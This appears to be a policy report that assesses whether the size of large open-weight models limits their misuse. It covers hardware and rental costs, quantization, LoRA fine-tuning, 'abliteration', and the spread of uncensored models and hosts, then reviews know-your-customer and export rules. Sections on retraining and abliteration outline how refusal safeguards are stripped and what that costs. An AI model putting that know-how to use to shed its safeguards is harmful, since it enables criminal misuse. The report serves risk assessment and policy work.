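|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 4-bit (4.8) | None | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Standard 3-bit (3.8) | 0.5% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Team's mixed 3-bit (3.6) | None | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Standard 2-bit (2.9) | 8.9% | 11.4% | Not tested |
| Mixed 2-bit (2.7) | Not tested | Not tested | 0.9% |

Compressing a model to 4 bits lowers its scores by an amount close to the random variation between runs. At 2 bits, the loss depends heavily on the compression method. The standard 2-bit version of V3 fell from 38% to 15% on AIME, while a mixed version of R1, which keeps the most sensitive parts at higher precision, lost less than two points. Because V3 and R1 are different models, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method, but the R1 result shows that a 2-bit copy can still be useful.

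Smaller models seem to lose more accuracy when quantized. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) tested compact models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and found that they lost almost no accuracy with 4-bit weights but at least 3% with 3-bit weights. In *HCInfer*, Xu, Zhuge and colleagues (2026) added a correction to a 4-bit model with 30 billion parameters. Its accuracy rose by 2.3% to 5.2% on two sets of school science questions and one of mathematics problems, which suggests that quantization had reduced accuracy by at least that much.

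These tests mostly consist of separate questions with short, checkable answers. They are a reasonable guide to one-off technical help, but a small loss of accuracy could matter more in a long task, where one mistake can spoil the later steps. None of the tests directly measures a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or weapons work.

A user with enough ordinary memory can avoid the loss. Wang and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3.1 at its original 8 bits and scored within one percentage point of the official results on two general knowledge tests. Moonshot, however, trained Kimi K3 to work at 4 bits. Converting it to another 4-bit format saves almost no memory, and going lower removes precision the model was trained to use. The DeepSeek results therefore can't show how well a 2-bit Kimi K3 would work.

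### Prices in late 2026

Memory has become much more expensive, so these alternatives are not as cheap as they were. Miller (2026) reports in *Apple reveals pricing for Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* that the 512 GB machine costs $22,299. The upgrade from 96 GB makes up $15,500 of that, or about $37 per extra gigabyte. That is about 3.9 times the price per gigabyte of the same upgrade in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*. Two 256 GB machines now cost less than one with 512 GB, as Pandey (2026) notes in *512GB Mac Studio arrives with a jaw-dropping price*, so each must cost less than about $11,150.

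The price of server memory has risen too. In a discussion on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 page on Hugging Face, one user said 32 GB of current server memory costs $1,000 or more. Another found second-hand 128 GB modules for about $2,000 each. At those prices, the 1,152 GB in Wang and colleagues' server would cost between $18,000 and $36,000, compared with about $3,500 at the $3 per GB in their paper. The $10,000 server that DeepSeek's engineers described in 2025 is therefore no longer a reliable guide to what a buyer would pay.

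The same discussion began with a plan to run Kimi K3 on a used server with 1.5 TB of older memory. The author, who had not yet built the machine, expected to spend between $6,230 and $9,150 and get 3 to 6 tokens per second. Both estimates look too optimistic. A commenter replied that older memory costs about $1,800 per 128 GB, which would raise the total to roughly $25,000. The author also assumed 50 billion active parameters, but the model has 104 billion, so a more likely speed is 1.5 to 3 tokens per second. Even at roughly $25,000, the machine would cost less than a twentieth as much as a B300 server.

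Linked desktops would be faster but more expensive. Three 512 GB Mac Studios would be a very tight fit for Kimi K3. Adding a 256 GB machine would bring the total to 1,792 GB for about $78,000. If the machines worked one after another, they could generate at most about 20 tokens per second, so it is reasonable to expect 10. In another discussion on Moonshot AI's page, a user recommended 16 linked DGX Sparks, at about $100,000 including the network equipment. The user reported that clusters of that size work, but had not yet run Kimi K3 on one.

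### Which misuses can wait

A machine running at 20 tokens per second generates about 1.7 million tokens a day. At 5 tokens per second it generates 432,000, and at 0.5 about 43,000. Whether a given speed is enough depends on the misuse.

Suppose a model answers 20 technical questions and writes 5,000 tokens for each, including its reasoning, for a total of 100,000 tokens. An AI agent that works through a computer intrusion in 500 steps of 2,000 tokens needs a million. A fraud operation that sends 20 messages of 100 tokens to each of 50,000 people needs 100 million. These token counts are invented, but they show how much the tasks differ in the amount of text they require.

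| Task | Tokens written | At 20 per second | At 5 per second | At 0.5 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 technical questions | 100,000 | 1.4 hours | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days |
| One agent, 500 steps | 1 million | 14 hours | 2.3 days | 23 days |
| Fraud against 50,000 people | 100 million | 58 days | 231 days | Over 6 years |

Slow hardware does little to hinder someone who has only 20 questions. A person planning a weapon over several months could wait two days for a laptop to answer them. This seriously weakens the claim that a model's size limits its misuse, because some of the most harmful uses may need very little text.

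Agents are more sensitive to speed. They read files, web pages and error messages as well as writing text, and at the speed of Li's laptop, reading a million tokens would add almost another day. An intruder who takes weeks also gives defenders more time to notice. But on a $22,000 desktop, one agent could finish in about a day.

Running many agents at once is much harder. A small machine gains little of the efficiency that a host gets from serving many customers together, because a few conversations mostly use different experts, and each expert adds to the weights that must be read. When Wang and colleagues went from one conversation to six, total output rose by only 61%, to about 35 tokens per second, or fewer than 6 per conversation.

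Slow output also limits mass fraud, though not small frauds. At 20 tokens per second, one machine can write about 17,000 messages of 100 tokens a day if the model does not reason at length first. A large operation could buy more machines, but a smaller model would usually write the messages well enough and much faster.

### What an assessor should record

An assessor should first choose the slowest speed that would still serve the misuse, since the cheapest suitable machine depends on it. The assessor should then record the cheapest machine that reaches that speed, its speed, the quality loss and the skill required, noting whether each speed was measured or estimated and the date of each price.

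| Entry, late 2026 | DeepSeek-V3, 4-bit | Kimi K3 as released, slow | Kimi K3 as released, faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-cost machine | One 512 GB Mac Studio, $22,299 | Used server with 1.5 TB, about $25,000 | Four linked Mac Studios, about $78,000 |
| Tokens per second | Over 20, measured on the older M3 Ultra | 1.5 to 3, estimated | About 10, estimated |
| Quality loss | Under 1% on nine tests | None from further quantization | None from further quantization |
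| Skill required | Installing a program and downloading the model | Building and tuning a server | Linking and maintaining several computers |

Skill deserves as much attention as price. Programs that rely on llama.cpp, such as Ollama and LM Studio, let people run models on a single computer without writing code. Linking computers is harder. Geerling had to start each Mac in recovery mode to switch on the fast connection, and run a cable from every machine to every other one. His prerelease software failed often enough that he was glad to have a script to restart the whole group. AI can supply some of the missing skill. One participant in the discussion of used servers had Kimi K3 review llama.cpp's code, then rewrote parts of it to run faster on old processors.

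Running a model like DeepSeek-V3 privately now costs about as much as a car, which a lone criminal with some savings can afford. Kimi K3 still requires either more money or more patience and technical skill. That excludes most casual users, but a criminal enterprise could run it without buying a GPU server.

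## Working out what it takes to retrain a model

Someone who runs a large model privately starts with the version its developer released, which may refuse harmful requests or lack some dangerous knowledge. Fine-tuning can change both. Retraining every parameter takes far more memory than running the model, but methods that use less memory need only roughly the same server as running it.

### Why full fine-tuning needs 16 bytes per parameter

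During training, the model makes predictions from example text, and the program measures how far they are from the desired answer. The program calculates a gradient for each parameter, a number showing how a small change in that parameter would affect the error. An optimizer uses the gradients to adjust the parameters, and the cycle repeats with the next examples.

The most common optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. Each adjustment is tiny and could disappear in the rounding of a 16-bit number, so the program also keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on training very large models, adds these up:

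2 (weights) + 2 (gradients) + 4 (precise copy) + 8 (Adam's two averages) = 16 bytes per parameter

Researchers still use this convention, for example in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026). The total leaves out the intermediate results of the calculation, which take up more memory as the training examples get longer. *ZeRO* cites GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its weights take up only 3 GB, but standard software could not train it on a 32 GB GPU. By the formula, the four items above would take up 24 GB, and the intermediate results would not fit in the remaining 8 GB.

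| Model | Memory for full fine-tuning | Smallest number of eight-GPU B300 servers | Purchase price at $550,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6,480 GB | 3 | $1.65 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10,736 GB | 5 | $2.75 million |
| Kimi K3 | 44,800 GB | 20 | $11 million |

These are minimum figures because they leave little room for intermediate results. Llama needs eight times the memory required to store its 16-bit weights, and Kimi K3 needs about 29 times the size of its download.

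The program also has to divide the memory load between GPUs. *Zero redundancy distributed learning with differential privacy* (2023) describes three levels of division. At the first two, every GPU still holds a complete copy of the weights, which for Llama would be 810 GB. The third level divides everything, so 24 B300 GPUs would hold 270 GB each.

Some of the training data held on the GPUs can go into ordinary server memory instead. *ZeRO-Offload* (2021) keeps the precise copy of the weights and Adam's averages there, and the CPU makes the adjustments. That moves 12 of the 16 bytes per weight off the GPUs. For Llama, 4,860 GB would go into ordinary memory, and the remaining 1,620 GB would fit on the GPUs of one B300 server. At the late-2026 memory prices in the previous section, the ordinary memory would cost roughly $76,000 to $152,000, much less than two more GPU servers.

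### How LoRA reduces the memory

LoRA avoids most of this hardware requirement by leaving the original weights fixed. Llama 3.1 405B has weight matrices of 16,384 by 16,384 numbers, or about 268 million each. LoRA adds two thin matrices beside each of them, one of 16,384 by 16 numbers and one of 16 by 16,384. Their product has the same shape as the original matrix, but the two together contain only about 524,000 numbers. The user chooses the 16, which is called the rank.

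Only the added numbers need gradients and optimizer records. The original weights still have to be in memory, because the model uses them to process the examples:

memory for LoRA = (total parameters × bytes per parameter) + (added parameters × 16 bytes) + intermediate results

At rank 16, adding these matrices throughout Llama's layers creates about 623 million new parameters, which take up 10 GB. DeepSeek-V3 needs roughly 107 GB because it has thousands of separate experts, and adapting all of them adds about 1% to each. Adapting only the attention layers takes less than 2 GB. The table's figures assume that the user adapts everything, and they don't include intermediate results.

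| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA on 16-bit weights | LoRA on 8-bit weights | LoRA on 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6,480 GB | 820 GB | 415 GB | 213 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10,736 GB | 1,449 GB | 778 GB | 443 GB |

LoRA cuts the memory needed for retraining to about an eighth if the weights stay at 16 bits, and to between a twenty-fourth and a thirtieth if they are quantized to 4 bits. At 4 bits, Llama needs three 80 GB GPUs for the weights and the matrices LoRA adds, and perhaps a fourth for the rest. Kimi K3's weights are already at about 4.5 bits. If the added matrices had 1% as many parameters as the model, they would need about 450 GB, and the total would still fit on one B300 server. Training software may not handle the released format well, and getting it to work takes skill.

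The slow machines described in the previous section are less suitable for retraining, which depends heavily on computing power, but retraining on them is possible. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a study of altered open-weight models, notes that Apple's software supports fine-tuning on the company's desktops and laptops.

### What a run costs

The amount of computation depends on the number of training tokens. Suppose someone trains on 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, three times over, for a total of 3 million tokens. DeepSeek's engineers estimate that training takes 2,448 billion operations per token for Llama 3.1 405B and 250 billion for DeepSeek-V3. If each GPU performs 400 trillion operations per second, Llama takes about five GPU-hours and DeepSeek-V3 about half an hour. Even at $10 per GPU-hour, the computing would cost about $50 for Llama and $5 for DeepSeek-V3. Real runs would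 cost more, because people have to load the model, fix mistakes and test the result, and because a mixture-of-experts model like DeepSeek-V3 is harder to train efficiently.

The best published cost figures for this estimate come from smaller models. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* cites a team that used LoRA to remove most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200, with 2024 technology. Another team needed 100 examples and about an hour on a consumer graphics card to make a Llama 2 model comply with nearly every request it had refused. Scaling the $200 run in proportion to parameters gives a little under $1,200 for Llama 3.1 405B. Coordinating several GPUs could raise this extrapolated cost, but it would have to be many times higher to stop a criminal with a modest budget.

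Adding knowledge or skills to a model costs more than removing its refusals. Training on a billion tokens would take about 1,700 GPU-hours for Llama and 174 for DeepSeek-V3, or $17,000 and $1,740 at the same assumed price. Collecting suitable data may be harder than paying for the computing. Developers can add dangerous skills through further training. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and the new model was so much better at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company delayed releasing the weights to allow time for safety testing. Z.ai had expertise and data that few misusers have, so its success is weak evidence of what a small group could do.

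### How well safeguards withstand retraining

Developers have tried to make models resist this kind of change. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that a user can overcome current methods in minutes with dozens of training examples. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make the work harder.

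The UK AI Security Institute, working with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, found that removing dangerous material before the original training could be over ten times as effective at resisting harmful fine-tuning as adding defences later. Casper and colleagues report that such filtering seems to work for whole areas of science, including biological threats, but not for simple tendencies such as refusing requests. Results also vary, and one attempt to filter the data for OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. It is unclear whether filtering could help at all with hacking, since attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

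An assessor should therefore check whether the released model has the dangerous knowledge. If it does, and has only been trained not to reveal it, retraining is a very small obstacle. If the developer kept that knowledge out of the model, a misuser has to find the data and pay for a longer training run.

People can also remove a model's refusals without retraining it. Researchers showed in 2024 that a small part of a model's internal workings can determine whether it refuses a request, and people now edit the weights directly to remove that part, producing what they call an "abliterated" model. Ready-made tools have made this much easier, so the cost of a fine-tuning run is best treated as an upper estimate of what it takes to remove refusals.

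### One altered copy can serve everyone

The cost of retraining a model limits who makes altered versions but has almost no effect on who uses them, because one person can retrain the model and share it with others. If retraining costs $1,200 and 1,000 people use the result, it comes to $1.20 per user. Each user still needs a desktop that costs at least $22,299 to run a model like DeepSeek-V3 privately.

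A retrained model can be easier to share than the full set of weights, because someone who used LoRA can publish just the added matrices. For Llama at rank 16, these would take up about 1.2 GB at 16 bits. Other people can then download the original weights from the developer and combine them with the matrices.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* shows how few people supply these models. It identified 8,608 altered models on Hugging Face in September 2025, from 1,303 accounts, with at least 43 million downloads. Five accounts were responsible for 61% of the downloads and twenty for 86%. One person may download the same file many times, so these figures don't measure the number of users. Many of the busiest accounts also repackage other people's altered models in smaller formats, so even fewer people may do the original work.

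The altered models mostly do what their makers intend. The study sent 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and five originals. On average, the altered models complied with 80% of the requests and the originals with 19%. Only about 3% of the altered models' responses were errors or nonsense. Model size made no consistent difference, but all the tests ran on a single 96 GB GPU, so they don't directly show how models as large as Kimi K3 would behave. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Anthropic removed the restrictions from GLM-5.3, a more capable model, and found that it complied with every harmful request in one set of tests.

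### How many altered models are very large

Stokel-Walker, writing for the publication Transformer, counted more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July 2026 with tags that indicate missing safeguards. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported over 6,000 abliterated models in May, up from about 600 in 2024. The 2025 count of 8,608 is higher because that study searched for more terms, including "roleplay" and "unlock", so the three counts can't be combined into a growth rate.

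Most of the altered models are small. In the 2025 study, the most common size was about 8 billion parameters, with around 1,750 models, followed by smaller clusters near 3 and 13 billion. Models of this size fit on a good consumer graphics card. *LibreAGI* (2026) reports the same pattern in a members-only archive that shares models through BitTorrent. On 30 November the archive's public catalogue had 33 entries, 23 of them altered to remove refusals. All 33 together took up about 936 GB, much less than Kimi K3 alone.

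Stokel-Walker gives no breakdown by size, but names altered versions of three of the most capable open-weight models: GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the same size as Kimi K3, according to TechNode, so very large altered models exist, though probably in small numbers. Even a small number matters, because a misuser needs only one that works. An assessor judging a particular release should look for altered versions of that model and its predecessors, since the total for the whole site consists mostly of small models.

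Removing the copies is difficult. Hugging Face prohibits models designed for unauthorised access or for writing malicious code, but that rule doesn't necessarily cover a model without safeguards. In early October the site took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for offensive cyber operations. Another altered GLM-5.3 from the same account was still available in November to users who accepted certain conditions. Archives like *LibreAGI* exist to keep models available after such removals. *LibreAGI* gives members four times the usual credit for sharing a model that has only one remaining copy. Large models make an archive more expensive to maintain, though Kimi K3 fits on a single 2 TB drive.

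### Companies that fine-tune models for customers

A person without suitable hardware can upload examples to a company and pay it to train the model on its own GPUs. This restores oversight, since the company can inspect the examples, test the finished model and refuse the job.

Inspecting the training examples has limits. Casper and colleagues cite research in which people tampered with models through commercial fine-tuning services, and other work in which harmless training data weakened a model's safeguards. If a few dozen examples are enough to tamper with a model, they may also be hard to find in a large upload. Testing the finished model against harmful requests should catch more, because it does not depend on recognising bad data.

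Companies may apply different checks, so an assessor has to ask each one what it screens, whether it tests the retrained model and whether customers can download that model. The last point matters most here because the company can still withdraw a model that stays on its servers. Once a customer has downloaded the model, the company can't withdraw it, and the customer has it without having paid for the hardware to retrain it.

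### Hosts that offer altered models

Hosting services could undo the remaining protection by running altered models for people who lack the hardware. This was rare until recently. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter in October 2025.

By late 2026 several companies were selling access to altered versions of large models. At the end of August, the start-up Abliteration launched a version of GLM-5.3 without its built-in refusals, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026). The company promotes it for offensive cyber work and security testing, and charges $20 a month (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month*). AllModels offers altered versions of GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from multiple providers, and automatically tries another provider if one is unavailable (*Abliterated Model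 Router*). Other hosts concentrate on smaller models. Featherless' *best uncensored ai models 2026* mentions a catalogue of 781 uncensored models, and its recommendations include several with 4 to 27 billion parameters.

These services seriously weaken the claim that size limits misuse. A casual user who cannot afford a server and does not know how to alter a model can use an altered model on the host's server for the price of a subscription. The host can still see requests as they arrive, and 商傳媒 reports that Abliteration's model does not produce text about child sexual abuse or self-harm. But the company allows much of what other hosts prohibit. It also advertises "zero retention by default" on its website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, which suggests that investigators may find no record of what a customer asked.

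American law did not block the service when it launched. 商傳媒 notes that the government's voluntary framework for checking new models did not cover open models, and that no federal policy required developers to build in particular safeguards.

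## Counting rented servers as a third option

Someone who wants to run a private copy of a large model can rent the hardware instead of buying it. Cloud companies rent GPU servers by the hour, and customers can load any weights onto them, including those of a model altered to remove refusals. The customer gets the speed of a hosted model without the host's filters. A model's size therefore limits misuse only if renting is too expensive for misusers or too easy to observe.

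### What a server costs by the day and the month

Published rental prices vary widely. Saturn Cloud's *Inference Provider Comparison Report* lists mid-2026 prices of about $7 an hour for one H200 GPU and $12 for one B300 at Fireworks AI, a hosting company. An eight-GPU server at those rates costs:

| | DeepSeek-V3 on eight H200s | Kimi K3 on eight B300s |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | $56 | $96 |
| One day | $1,344 | $2,304 |
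| 30 days | $40,320 | $69,120 |
| Purchase price | At most about $550,000 | About $550,000 |
| Days of rental that cost as much as buying | At most about 409 | About 239 |

These figures are probably too high for a bare server, because Fireworks also manages the machine. It charges about $7 an hour per H100, an older chip, while Nebius charges about $3.85 and RunPod between $1.99 and $2.89. The 4-bit version of DeepSeek-V3 fits on eight H100s, which cost $382 to $555 a day at RunPod's prices. The discount on bare B300 servers may be smaller, since the chips are newer.

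Few misusers need a server for a month. The next table gives the cost of running Kimi K3 on the $96-an-hour server for the three tasks in the section on slower machines. The estimates are based on 100 tokens per second for a single conversation, a little below the 118 that vLLM's developers measured on 16 GPUs. For the fraud, they are based on 50 simultaneous conversations at 40 tokens per second each. The customer also pays for the time it takes to download the 1.56 TB of weights, which is about 20 minutes on a 10-gigabit connection ($33) and three and a half hours on a 1-gigabit one ($333).

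| Task | Tokens written | Time spent writing | Rental cost, including the download | Host's charge for the same output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 technical questions | 100,000 | 17 minutes | $60 to $360 | $0.09 to $0.35 |
| One agent, 500 steps | 1 million | 2.8 hours | $300 to $600 | $0.87 to $3.50 |
| Fraud against 50,000 people | 100 million | 14 hours | $1,370 to $1,670 | $87 to $350 |

The last column uses the range of list prices that Saturn Cloud gives for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, so a host may charge more for Kimi K3. The column also leaves out the charge for text the model reads, which can be substantial for an agent.

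For a small job, renting privately costs at least a hundred times as much as using a host. A legitimate customer would rarely pay that without a strong need for confidentiality. But the total is only a few hundred dollars, which a criminal who expects to steal thousands can afford. Renting also removes much of the protection that slow hardware gives against mass fraud. A $22,000 desktop would take 58 days to handle the 100 million tokens, while the rented server takes less than a day.

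Only very heavy users would save money by renting. At $1.93 per million tokens, the highest average price measured in Saturn Cloud's comparison, a customer would have to process about 1.2 billion tokens a day before the B300 server was cheaper. Saturn Cloud's own example, which uses a smaller model, puts the break-even point at 90 to 110 million tokens a month, but the prices it gives imply 90 to 110 billion. An assessor who used the smaller number would greatly overestimate how many ordinary customers have a financial reason to rent.

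Running a model on rented servers takes less skill than running it on linked desktops. Vast.ai, a marketplace for rented GPUs, offers templates that start Kimi K3 on suitable hardware. Saturn Cloud, which sells software for managing rented GPUs, estimates that engineering multiplies the cost of self-hosting by three to five, but that estimate applies to a company running a reliable service for many users. One person running one model needs much less engineering.

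### What the rental company can see

A rental company knows a good deal about the account and the machine, but normally nothing about the conversation.

| Information | What the company normally has | What it can suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Contact details, and sometimes verified documents | Whom investigators should look for |
| Payment | The payment method and billing history | Whether several accounts belong together |
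| Hardware | The type and number of GPUs, and the hours of use | Which models would fit |
| Network traffic | The amount, timing and addresses at each end | A download the size of a known model, or an attack on other computers |
| Power and GPU activity | Readings from the machine over time | Whether the job looks like training or running a model |
| Prompts and outputs | Normally nothing | – |

The company owns the hardware, so in principle it could often inspect the server's memory or disks, but its contracts with customers and its reputation are strong reasons not to. Some newer chips support confidential computing, which encrypts data while it is in use so that even the hardware's owner cannot easily read it.

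*Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim and co-authors, argues that cloud companies can tell, without reading customers' data, roughly what type of job is running and how much computing it has used. Training usually keeps all the GPUs busy for long periods, with heavy traffic between them, while the load from running a model rises and falls with the requests. These signals help to find someone training a very large model, but they are much less useful against misuse, because a hospital summarising patient records and a criminal writing malware can produce the same pattern of activity.

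Some misuse produces signs outside the conversation. If an AI agent attacks other computers directly from the rented server, the victims can trace the traffic to the rental company and complain. Asking a model twenty questions about a weapon produces no such traffic, so in such cases the company's records can help only after investigators have found a suspect or a server by other means.

### How checks differ between types of company

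No general American rule requires companies to verify the identity of everyone who rents a GPU server. Companies must avoid dealing with sanctioned people but otherwise mostly choose their own checks, so practices vary among companies of the same type.

Large cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google usually limit how many powerful GPUs a new account can use. A customer who wants an eight-GPU server has to request a higher limit, which lets the provider consider the account's history and the customer's stated purpose. These providers also have large teams that handle fraud and complaints. But when they review a request, they are often mainly concerned with whether the customer will pay, so approval is weak evidence that anyone has considered misuse.

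Specialist GPU companies range from firms that sign long contracts with AI developers to services that let a customer start a single machine within minutes. A contract for hundreds of GPUs normally involves sales staff and credit checks, while someone renting one server for an afternoon may deal only with a website.

Peer-to-peer marketplaces list machines that belong to other companies or individuals. The marketplace has the customer's account and payment details, while the machine's owner can observe its power use and network traffic, so an investigator may need records from both. Renting this way is also risky for the misuser, because a stranger physically controls the machine.

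Many companies sell both bare servers and access to models, as Saturn Cloud points out. An assessor therefore has to check, for each product, who controls the software, whether the company verifies identity or only payment, what it records and for how long, and who handles complaints.

### Proposals for know-your-customer checks

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim made an early detailed proposal in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They borrowed the idea from banking, where firms must verify their clients and report suspicious ones. Under their scheme, American cloud companies would verify customers who used more than a set amount of computing, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. The government would adjust the threshold over time so that it covered only developers of the most advanced models. Egan and Heim also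 saw an advantage over controls on chip sales, because a cloud company can cut off access at any time. The United States had not adopted the scheme by late 2026.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes a broader role for cloud companies. Besides keeping records, they would protect valuable models from theft, verify what customers were doing and enforce rules by suspending service. It covers companies that supply computing at large scale, and the main trigger is again how much computing a job uses, particularly for training. This too remains a proposal, although an American rule then in preparation could be seen as a first step.

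The Commerce Department published that proposed rule, which had two parts with very different triggers, in January 2024. The first part would require American providers of cloud infrastructure and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use* explains. Providers and resellers would use these programmes to determine which customers were foreign and verify their identities. This duty would apply from the time a customer opened an account, however little computing they used. The second part would require providers to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. President Biden's 2023 executive order, the basis for these reports, set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros).

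President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The identification programmes are based on an earlier order, from January 2021, but the Commerce Department does not appear to have issued a final rule. IANS' *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. The bill suggests that no general duty to report exists.

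The Remote Access Security Act deals with export controls, the rules on which American technology can go abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing cloud computing is not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore often rent one in another country. The Act would let BIS regulate this kind of remote access, issue licences and impose penalties.

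According to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), the Act applies when a foreign person uses a network to reach controlled American technology located elsewhere and BIS considers a restriction necessary for national security. The Act sets no computing threshold and does not itself require identity checks. BIS would decide later which chips, customers and uses to restrict, and companies would then need to know who their customers were to comply.

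The House passed the Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The Senate had not voted on its version by the end of July. In *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the research organisation IAPS argues that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly and should cover more services.

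The Act could also pass as part of the annual defence bill, but it does not appear to be among the chip measures closest to being included. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported a move in July to add three export-control measures to the bill, apparently the AI Overwatch, MATCH and Chip Security Acts. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

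### Rules already in force

BIS brought in a rule on remote access on 19 November 2026, without waiting for Congress. BIS (2026) said the rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to certain customers. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose parent company is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

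The rule defines "significant" by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. The licence requirement starts above 12 million TPP at one data centre, or across several that work as a single unit.

An earlier rule, from January 2026, does require know-your-customer checks for some chips exported to China. It allows case-by-case approval of these exports, and one condition is that the buyer must use "rigorous" checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026). The checks are meant to exclude parties that American export rules prohibit, which would not necessarily include an ordinary fraudster.

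### Whether training triggers would catch one server

A person who rents a server to run Kimi K3 isn't training anything, so a rule about training doesn't apply to them. Extending the rule to running a model would make little difference, because the thresholds are so high.

Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, or about 208 billion operations per token for Kimi K3. At 100 tokens per second, a single user would take about 150,000 years to reach 10^26 operations. The eight B300s would need 26 years even if they ran constantly at their theoretical maximum of about 1.2 × 10^17 operations per second.

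| Trigger | What one eight-GPU B300 server reaches | Caught? |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations, from the 2023 executive order | 26 years at maximum speed | No |
| A cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, from the same order | About 0.1% of the threshold | No |
| 12 million TPP, from the November 2026 rule | About 480,000 TPP, or 4% | Not on its own |
| A foreign customer opening an account, from the January 2024 proposal | Any use at all | Yes, if the customer is foreign |

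About 25 such servers would reach the November rule's threshold. Older chips fall even further short. Compute Law Blog reports that the January 2026 rule covers chips below 21,000 TPP, and eight of those would reach at most 1.4% of the November threshold. However, the November rule appears to count all the relevant customers of a data centre together, so a small customer could fall under a licence that the data centre needs because of larger ones.

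Retraining falls below the thresholds too. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on a billion tokens, far more than anyone needs to remove its refusals, takes about 2.4 × 10^21 operations, roughly one forty-thousandth of 10^26. A provider would not have had to report even the original training of DeepSeek V3, which took about 3.7 × 10^24 operations (14.8 trillion tokens at 250 billion operations per token).

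European law has the same gap. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that such thresholds work for developers of the most advanced models but give regulators little control over people who adapt and run finished ones. Removing a model's safeguards takes too little computing to reach the level at which the person doing it acquires a developer's duties.

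Another American rule excluded open-weight models by definition. In its *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025, BIS told cloud companies to treat a training job for a foreign customer as a warning sign if the rule controlled the weights of the model being trained. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the controlled models were closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026.

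The thresholds may still suit their original purpose, which is to show governments who is building powerful new models or to slow China's AI development, but an official cannot cite them as protection against someone running an existing model. The rules also focus on foreign customers, so an American extremist renting an American server would fall outside the January 2024 proposal's identity checks, the Remote Access Security Act and the November rule.

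A trigger suited to this kind of misuse would have to depend on the account or the machine. Lawmakers could require identity checks for every customer, foreign or domestic, or for anyone renting a server with more than, say, 600 GB of GPU memory. Either rule would cover someone renting the smallest standard server that can run DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K3. It would also cover many universities, start-ups and hospitals, and most objections to know-your-customer rules concern customers like these.

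### Objections and replies

Privacy is the main worry for customers. Identity records reveal who is doing sensitive work, and a company that holds them can lose them in a breach or hand them to a government. Monitoring jobs is more intrusive, since even a job's timing and size can reveal something about a customer's business. Heim and co-authors reply that companies already hold most of the information their scheme needs and would not have to read prompts or outputs. That reply is convincing for a record of who rented which server, but weaker for any scheme meant to detect misuse, which would probably require reading those prompts and outputs.

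Verifying customers and keeping records takes staff and software, and a large cloud provider can spread the expense over many more customers than a small GPU company can. The rule could therefore push business towards the largest providers. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* makes the related argument that export controls in general raise American companies' costs and may lose them customers to foreign rivals if allied countries do not adopt similar rules.

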